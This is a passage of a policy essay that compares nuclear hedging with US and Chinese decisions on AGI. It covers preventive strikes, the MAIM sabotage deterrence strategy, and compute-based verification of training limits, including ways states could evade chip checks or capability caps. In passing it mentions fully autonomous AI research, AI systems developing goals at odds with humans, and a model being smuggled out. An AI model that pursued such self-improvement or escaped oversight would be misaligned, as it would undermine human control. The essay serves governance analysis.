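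Force is the hardest case because it can both delay a bomb and make leaders more determined to have one. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. Although the program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was close to a weapons capability ten years later. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, also doubts that the attack gained much, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon.

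A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an undecided state has a 10 percent chance of deciding to build in any year and would have a bomb one year after deciding. An attack increases that year to four. It may also anger or frighten the leaders enough to raise the yearly chance of a decision to 40 percent. If nobody intervenes again and the state never changes its mind, the chance that it has a bomb is:

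| Within | No attack | Attack, chance of deciding stays at 10 percent | Attack, chance rises to 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 34% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 years | 61% | 47% | 95% |

The attack works for the first few years in either case. Against an undecided state, it makes a bomb more likely over ten years if it raises the yearly chance of a decision to build one above about 15 percent. Against a state that has already decided, it delays the bomb from the first year to the fourth. The same attack can therefore be useful against a state that has decided and harmful against one that has not, so it matters a great deal which one a government is facing.

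The numbers are invented, and three years may overstate the delay. According to US assessments that The Jerusalem Post reported in July 2026, the strikes on Iran might have delayed its nuclear program by only six months if it had started repairs immediately.

Defenders of preventive attacks have good replies. The calculation leaves out anything that might happen during the delay. Iraq's program, for example, ended after the country's defeat in the 1991 war, before it had produced a bomb. An attacker can also strike again. Most importantly, waiting for proof of a decision may mean waiting until nobody can prevent the bomb. Isfahani argues that outsiders who rely on Iranian restraint could be proved wrong "in an instant". He points out that Iran had long limited its missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometers. But on March 20, 2026, it fired two toward the base at Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometers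 away. Iran denied doing so.

That example supports Isfahani's warning that a government can quickly drop a limit it set for itself. The example is also evidence against using force to preserve such limits, because Iran launched the missiles at the height of a war, after an airstrike had killed the leader behind the policy.

Waiting has benefits for outside governments, as it does for hedgers. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, which examines Israel's policy of striking hostile nuclear programs, notes that less radical solutions may appear over time. The hostile regime may change, or major powers may end the program by other means, as they did in Libya. The case for waiting is strongest when a state is years from a weapon and outsiders have a good chance of noticing an order to build one, and much weaker when the state is weeks away and has buried its plants.

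### How to word an assessment

Loose wording can undo careful analysis. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) discusses Voice of America's count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. He finds that most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures. But in the fall of 2022 there was evidence that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use. If all 135 are called threats, people may stop preparing for a real one. The phrase "pursuing nuclear weapons" causes a similar problem when it is used for a wish to have them, an option to build them and an order to build them.

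An assessment should therefore give separate estimates for what a state can do, whether its leaders have already decided, and whether they will decide later. For the invented country, it might say:

- The country could build a crude device about a year after deciding to. Confidence is high about the uranium and low about the warhead work.
- There is about a 20 percent chance that its leaders have already decided to build a weapon, and about a 65 percent chance that they are keeping the option open without having decided.
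- If they are undecided, there is about a 10 percent chance that they will decide to build within the next year. An attack on the enrichment plant could raise this to 40 percent.

These estimates rest on different evidence. Inspectors can help a great deal with the first. The second needs sources close to the leadership. The third is a forecast that a single death or election can overturn. An agency could combine the last two and report a 26 percent chance that the leaders will have decided within a year. But a minister who saw only that figure would not know whether to put more effort into finding a secret program or into persuading leaders not to start one.

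Definitions should appear next to the judgments they limit. Ford complained that a 2010 US government report repeated the 2007 finding that Iran had "halted" its weapons program but left out the footnote limiting that finding. The sentence could have said that Iran had stopped designing warheads but was still enriching uranium.

Analysts should also state what they assume other governments will do. Otherwise a minister might read "10 percent" as a reason to bomb the plant before the leaders decide, even though the analysts think bombing it would make the leaders four times as likely to decide to build a weapon.

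## What the American and Chinese governments have decided about advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. Leading American companies are openly trying to build AGI. Many people in Washington believe, based on Chinese documents, that China's government is racing to build it too. Others read the same documents and conclude that Beijing mostly wants to use AI to improve factories and hospitals. No published document shows either government ordering anyone to build AGI.

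Rivals care about each other's intentions because of what they expect AGI to do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among US policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepts all three has to find out early what a rival intends, because it would be too late to respond once the rival had built AGI. But if Beijing is not racing, American efforts to beat it could persuade Chinese leaders that they should race.

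### The case that Beijing has committed itself

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces general AI through eight years of Party and government texts. China's 2017 AI plan included theories of general AI among its research aims. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI was a key lever for winning the global competition in technology. The city of Beijing backed a research institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on several subfields of AGI, and Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. That August the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" Opinions, a program for spreading AI through the economy.

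Johnson makes a good case that this emphasis on applications doesn't rule out an interest in AGI. He argues that the Party sees the two as reinforcing each other. Applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research could give China a general AI that the Party controls.

In March 2026, five months after his article, China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities through 2030. The plan calls for exploring paths toward AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

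Company leaders have been more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, considers AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These statements are fairly good evidence of what the leaders want, although some of the leaders were also courting investors. The statements are much weaker evidence of what the government wants, since none of these people can decide for the state.

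In a 2025 assessment, US intelligence agencies said that Beijing was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, Dawn reported. Their next assessment described AI as a "defining technology" and China as the "most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). These judgments concern China's rank and ability. A country could become the top AI power by selling the most widely used models and robots, without ever deciding to build AGI.

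### The case that it has not

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first and that American companies are the ones racing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says most Chinese developers compete instead on getting more out of each chip, spreading their models by giving them away, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It treats Liang and Wu as exceptions.

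ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a believer and a skeptic in early 2025 and judged that the skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. Much of that case was about money and chips. A ministry had made AGI a priority in a round of funding, but it listed AGI alongside the metaverse, and the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that money had to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI.

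The believer replied that China would be building huge clusters if American export controls had not kept it from buying the chips. The skeptic answered that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had spread them across small and often underused sites. The skeptic thought China had not built huge clusters because it did not believe in AGI.

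Later events support the skeptic on this point. Brookings notes that when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favor its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years and was determined to get there first would probably have bought as many of the chips as it could, while one aiming for AGI in 2035 might reasonably have refused them. The limits are therefore evidence against a rush to build AGI more than against a long-term plan to build it.

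Beijing's support for open models also fits poorly with a race for lasting dominance. Xi promoted open-source technology and a new global AI order in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). A leader who thought the first country to build AGI would win everything would have a strong reason to stop companies from giving away their best work. But China's models trail the best American ones, and a country that is behind may benefit more from the users it gains by sharing its models than it is harmed by the secrets it reveals.

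### The same documents, read two ways

Both sides rely heavily on a few official texts, and they disagree partly about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the American sense, or simply AI that is useful for many purposes.

| Text | Evidence of commitment | Evidence of something less |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | It included general AI among its research aims | The term could then safely be read as general-purpose AI |
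| Politburo meeting, spring 2023 | The leaders stressed developing AGI soon after ChatGPT appeared | A *People's Daily* article later explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks |
| "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | They set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, which Johnson links to AGI | They never mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | It lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models | It speaks only of exploring paths, with no deadline |

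The last row is the believers' best textual evidence. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that readers can no longer assume the drafters had only chatbots in mind, because the plan treats the two as separate tracks. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the Chinese term still does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English one, and that much of the plan's language on AI repeats the "AI+" Opinions almost word for word.

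The two sides would also accept different evidence. Johnson writes that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI "even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would confirm his view, and he names nothing that would refute it. ChinaTalk, however, says it would change its assessment if the government or major investors started radically centralizing resources while also changing their tone in public. Transformer similarly considers centralized computing power necessary for a serious state effort, and finds no concerted move toward it.

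That is the better test because either result is possible, but it is suited to detecting an American kind of project. Many leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so a Chinese program might put more of its money into robots. Chinese labs may also do the relevant work without calling it AGI. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax has said that AI writes 80 percent of its new code. American labs would call this work a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but neither organization used the phrase.

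Qian concludes that official mentions of AGI are a poor guide to how hard China is pushing for advanced AI, and recommends watching what the labs can do. This is good advice for estimating capability, but it cannot settle intent, because a company that only wants to sell better software would also automate its programming.

### A question Beijing may not have settled

China's leaders may be building chips, power plants, data centers and a trained workforce that would be useful for either AGI or ordinary industry, without having chosen between them. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and transformative.

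The wording of the Five-Year Plan fits this explanation well. According to Trivium China, the plan calls on the state to take "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology. But the government promises only to explore AGI and to study the feasibility of very large computing clusters. If it had decided to build AGI quickly, it would more likely have ordered the clusters. If it cared only about current applications, it would have had little reason to mention AGI. Trivium reads "exploring" as a hedge and suggests that Beijing may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept.

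The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and infers that the drafters probably did not understand AGI's importance. They may have understood it but had no agreed policy to write down.

Chinese leaders still appear to be learning about advanced AI. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article did not call for slowing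 down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. The warning is only modest evidence of indecision, because a government that had decided to build AGI might also publish one.

The documents do not show that Beijing is deliberately keeping an AGI option open, as a nuclear hedger does with the bomb. Japanese diplomats wrote in 1969 that their country should keep the potential to make nuclear weapons, and no comparable Chinese paper on AGI is public. China also has other reasons to build most of what it is building. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) connects China's interest in robots to its aging population and cites a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. China's leaders may not have thought much about AGI, in which case they have no AGI policy for spies to discover.

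Public texts are also a poor way to detect a secret decision. A five-year plan tells officials and companies what to do, and a government would leave out anything it wanted to hide. On the available evidence, the best explanation of China's behavior through 2026 is that its leaders had not decided. But that conclusion deserves less confidence than the same one about Japan, where historians can read what officials wrote in secret.

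The dispute may stem partly from how the question is framed. American analysts usually ask whether China intends to build a system that improves itself in a data center until it surpasses everyone. Chinese officials who understand AGI as a capable robot, or as a model that does many jobs, could sincerely commit to building it without having decided to build the kind of system the Americans fear.

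### Applying the same questions to Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The commission can only make recommendations, much like the scholars who advised Japan's Cabinet on nuclear weapons, but an analyst in Beijing could have reported its proposal as the American plan.

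Presidents have adopted narrower policies. Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. Transformer attributes the restrictions partly to fear of what would happen if a rival got AGI first, so they are evidence that the administration intended to slow China down, but they do not show that Biden had decided to build AGI. Donald Trump's November 2025 order *Launching the Genesis Mission* invoked the Manhattan Project, but the program it created uses AI to speed up scientific research.

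Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". According to Transformer, the administration pursues dominance mainly by getting other countries to adopt American hardware and software. Officials disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". A skeptic could describe American policy in 2025 in nearly the same terms as China's.

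On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

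The American government adopted the word "superintelligence" before defining it, so an analyst who counted mentions of it in American documents would have wrongly concluded that Washington had committed itself that day to building superintelligence. Beijing could misread this order just as an analyst could misread a Chinese plan by putting great weight on half a sentence about AGI.

Trump's other actions are mixed. That September, he told the United Nations he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Days later, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, and the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with leading companies (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On November 20, after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed to do "some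 joint guardrails". He has not publicly said how far he wants the technology to go.

The American research organization RAND has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it as spending money now to preserve options because nobody knows which path to superintelligence is best. Unlike the Chinese texts, the proposal explicitly argues for hedging. RAND advises the American government but does not set its policy.

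The American government may never have to decide whether to build AGI, because private companies do most of the building. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Qian reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants AI to be able to build its own successor by 2028. If one of these companies succeeds, the United States will have AGI without a president ordering it. A report that "the United States intends to build AGI" would therefore be misleading about the government, even though it would be accurate about several companies. China's leaders might not care about the difference between the companies and the government, since the government encourages the companies and buys from them.

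Companies also influence what each government believes about the other. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

Even the companies attach conditions to their plans. On November 30, 2026, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In the same proposal, they asked AI labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If OpenAI itself judges whether building superintelligence would mean losing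 human control, outsiders can learn little from its statement about what it will do, as with Iran's statements about threats to its existence. They could learn much more from an agreed limit that they could measure.

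## Whether the argument carries over to AI programs

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also hard to detect, private organizations do much of the development, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because we can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

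The undecided hedger argument depends on four claims about nuclear programs: that states often benefit from waiting, that hedgers and bomb-builders do much of the same work, that the two are hard to tell apart by the usual signs, and that many hedgers had not decided whether to build a bomb. Some of these claims are more plausible for AI than for nuclear weapons, and others are less so. Whether the argument carries over also depends on whether outsiders are worried that a government will decide to train a dangerously capable model or that it will decide to use one against other countries.

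### When waiting is cheap

A nuclear hedger pays for an enrichment plant that its reactors don't need. A government that funds data centers, power stations and computer science degrees benefits from them even if it never tries to build AGI. In the earlier worked example, hedging cost 1 and was worth 3. If the same capacity earned 2 in ordinary business, keeping the option would be worth 6. A government might build that capacity without thinking about the option. More states can therefore have an AI option without deciding what to do with it, which makes the undecided hedger problem worse.

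Waiting makes sense only if the state can still catch up later. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country whose AI systems took over AI research could leave its rivals far behind. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to decide early, while one who expects slower progress can put off the choice. Analysts therefore need to know how fast a country's leaders expect AI to advance. Beijing's limits on imports of American chips are one clue to what its leaders expect.

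### The same model for a hospital and an army

Civilian and military work overlap even more in AI programs than in nuclear programs. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, attributes this to foundation models, large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help army medics sort the wounded, and one that answers customers' questions could analyze intelligence. Because a country can easily switch a model between such uses, other states have trouble inferring why it is developing one.

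Hickey finds this ambiguity at every stage: in the data, algorithms and chips that go into a model, in what the model can do, in the products that developers build with it, and in how people use those products. Of the inputs, he considers computing power the most promising for telling civilian from military work. He also notes that AI could help analysts spot patterns of military activity, so its overall effect on the problem is uncertain.

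Hickey builds on work by Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman, who classify dual-use technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military uses. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when uses are hard to distinguish, but letting them see more reveals other secrets when the technology is highly integrated. Technologies with both problems are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey thinks foundation models generally have both.

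Civilian and military enrichment plants are hard to tell apart, but they have few ties to the rest of the economy or the armed forces. An inspector at one learns little about either, so governments can tolerate the visit. An inspector in a data center, however, might learn about a company's trade secrets, its customers' business and the army's supply system.

The United States and the Soviet Union ran into both difficulties when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said they would not use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to prove it. Those talks failed, and so did later ones in the 1980s.

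Ambiguity this widespread makes warning signs less informative. In the nuclear example, purely civilian programs produced the signs only 5 percent of the time. Huge facilities, military contracts and secrecy are common at ordinary AI companies, so suppose the figure for AI is 60 percent and the other numbers stay the same. After seeing the signs, an analyst should put the chance of a civilian program at 68 percent, an undecided hedger at 24 percent and a decision at 7 percent. These are close to the starting figures of 70, 25 and 5, so the signs provide almost no information.

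An analyst who ignored hedging and kept the nuclear figure of 5 percent would again put the chance of a decision at 56 percent. Using the right figure for civilian programs would lower that chance to just below 10 percent. Analysts of AI may therefore be more likely to mistake an ordinary business for a secret program than to mistake a hedger for one.

### Capability before any decision

A nuclear hedger that chooses to arm itself must still order weapons work, which gives foreign agencies something to look for. A trained AI model, however, may already have the ability that other countries fear. A company might train a model to write software and find that it is also very good at breaking into foreign computer networks. Using that model for a cyberattack may take very little further work, although a model that controls weapons would still have to run on military hardware and pass tests.

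This removes one part of the undecided hedger problem. Once such a model exists, rivals no longer need to ask whether anyone decided to build it, and could in principle find out what it can do by testing it. But it is harder for them to judge whether the model will be used, because a government could decide to use it and act on that decision the same day. The country would be like a state that had acquired a bomb without ever deciding to build one. An accurate report that its leaders had ordered nothing would be much less reassuring than the same report about a nuclear hedger.

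Companies may also hold the plans that intelligence agencies are looking for. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning to hand AI research over to AI systems. A company's plan has budgets and schedules that a spy could steal. If an agency only wants to know whether anyone in a country means to build AGI, the answer may be public. But the government may still not have decided what to do with the result. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that leading Chinese companies must assist their government at any time. Beijing could therefore acquire an advanced model by asking for it, without having ordered anyone to build it.

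Nuclear analysts can estimate roughly how many bombs a stock of enriched uranium could make. There is no equivalent calculation for AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that AI "escapes easy counting". AI Frontiers gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals.

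Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and outsiders' estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A country with very few chips is therefore unlikely to lead, but a count of its chips is a poor guide to what it has already built.

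The claim that many hedgers had not decided is the hardest to apply to AI. The nuclear evidence covers about thirty countries and includes archives for a few of them, while the AI evidence is limited to two leading governments and a few years of public documents. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which agrees with the evidence on Beijing's plans. But one case cannot establish how common indecision is, so any starting probability for AI is largely a guess.

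### A computing center with no order behind it

A hypothetical agreement bans training any AI model above a set level of capability. One member's defense ministry then pays for a data center with 100,000 advanced chips. The cabinet wants it for weapons simulations and weather forecasts, and plans to rent out the remaining capacity. Ministers also agree that the center would be useful if the agreement collapsed, but nobody has given an order to train a banned model.

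| What a rival sees | What it suggests | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The defense ministry pays for the center | The purpose is military | The ministry wants simulations and had the money |
| Half the chips have no announced user | The state is preparing one enormous training run | Officials expect demand to grow and want a reserve |
| The site is secret and heavily guarded | The state is hiding a violation | The state fears spies and sabotage |
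| The center hires people who have trained large models | Training is about to start | They are adapting existing models for army logistics |

Each suspicion is reasonable, and the rival would see the same things if the cabinet had secretly ordered a banned model.

Counting the chips would help the rival estimate how soon the state could break the agreement. Suppose the center performs 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> useful operations a day and training a banned model takes 10<sup>27</sup>. The training would take about 286 days. If better algorithms cut the required computation by two-thirds each year, it would take about 95 days a year later and 32 days after two years. A nuclear hedger usually has to install centrifuges or enrich more uranium to get closer to a bomb, but this state would get much closer to a banned model without buying more chips or changing its intentions.

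Now suppose inspectors can check how much computation each actual training run used and how many chips worked on it together. The largest run used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fiftieth of what a banned model needs. If the rival had seen a 20 percent chance of a secret banned run at the center, and the check would catch four out of five such runs without false alarms, a clean result would lower that chance to about 5 percent. The rival still would not know whether ministers will order a banned model next year, but it would have good evidence that they are complying now, without having to ask why they built the center.

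The check has a weakness because inspectors measure computation, while the agreement limits capability. Kaplan discusses a similar problem with a limit proposed in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. That limit would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. A state could stay within a limit on loss and add forbidden abilities afterward, so inspectors would also have to test finished models. Even the developers might not know that a model had exceeded the agreement's limit until they tested it, so a state could break the agreement without having decided to.

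### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja defend a strategy that Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed earlier in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The three expect that no major power would do nothing while a rival used AI to gain lasting dominance. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They want to make the threats more orderly, with agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and ways to verify what each side is doing.

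Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison is awkward for their case because those attacks hit a state that had probably not decided to build a bomb, and may have pushed it closer to deciding to build one.

A rival could easily mistake an undecided AI program for a bid for dominance. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then lead to retaliation. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats a clearly communicated red line as part of deterrence.

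Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do name a red line. It is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague. Their red line answers the undecided hedger problem well because it concerns an activity. A state that only owned a large computing center would not have crossed it, whatever its ministers intended.

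It is hard to tell whether anyone has crossed the line. The research organization METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Foreign spies would have less evidence. They might find fully autonomous research easier to recognize than the partial automation METR was assessing, but by then the rival would already have crossed the line.

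Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between the start of autonomous research and superintelligence, while one of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks. Rivals can wait for autonomous research to start before they act if they would then have months to respond. If they would have only days, they will be tempted to attack the chips and data centers beforehand, when an undecided state looks just like one that is about to make a bid for superintelligence.

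Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But everyone can tell that blacking out a country is hostile. An undecided government with an AI program, though, may think it is doing ordinary research and not realize that a rival sees the program as a bid for dominance.

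A state's response to threats is also poor evidence of what it wants. If a rival protects its AI projects against sabotage and rejects talks and transparency even after milder attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja think others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". An undecided state would have good reasons to protect its data centers too. Suppose 90 percent of states making a bid would protect them, and 60 percent of undecided states would. An analyst who started with even odds and saw this protection should raise the chance of a bid to only 60 percent. A refusal to talk might be stronger evidence, although some governments would refuse in order to protect military secrets.

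Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. If they are right, states are less likely to bomb an undecided program, but the threat of sabotage is also less credible. Cyberattacks seem more plausible, and could also cause confusion. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that governments may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts. This would be especially likely if each side expected sabotage.

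### Agreements about acts and agreements about purpose

Governments could agree not to develop AI "for military purposes" or "to seek dominance". Nobody could enforce either promise by inspecting a model, because a hospital and an army could use the same one. A government that had not decided how to use its AI might not know whether it was complying.

Rules about acts, like those James Acton favors for nuclear programs, avoid the need to judge intent. Hickey looks to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors had to check whether the missiles existed, not why either side wanted them. He suggests limits on particular weapon platforms that use AI, which are easier to identify than the models inside them. Limits on training runs would apply the same principle before a dangerous model exists.

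Inspectors would still need a way to check the runs without learning everything else in the data center. Confidentiality is a strong concern even when a company has let evaluators in. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". Governments would also have military secrets to protect.

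AI chips that each carry a secure extra processor might help. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe such chips in *Part III* of their work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The processor could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do, for example that it took no part in a training run above an agreed size. If the claims were narrow enough, a rival could check compliance and learn little else.

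Both sides would have to trust the device's design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy is to build each device with two processors, one from each side, and have it shut down if the processors' outputs differ. Inspectors would also have to catch tampering. If they thoroughly tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100.

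These odds make the method better suited to limits on training than to limits on use. A state would need to compromise a large number of chips to train a banned model in secret, but a few would be enough to adapt an existing model for a forbidden purpose, and one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. A state could also use chips without the extra processor, so Aarne and Petrie want a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. They expect intelligence agencies to look for violations, and spies can find an unregistered data center.

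Companies can make some of this easier before any treaty exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee that work and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Such reports could show that a willing company is approaching the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, but they would not help with a government that refused to take part.

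Governments would also have to agree on where to set a limit. According to research Hatz describes, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear work because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a limit set just above the best American model in the same way.

Even a fair limit would leave room for hedging, as the NPT does. After two years, the imaginary computing center could lawfully be 32 days from a banned model. The agreement could also cap the number of chips that may work together on one training run. With a cap of 10,000, the banned model would take about 317 days. A state that wanted to go faster would have to break the cap, and inspectors could report that violation without knowing what the state had decided.
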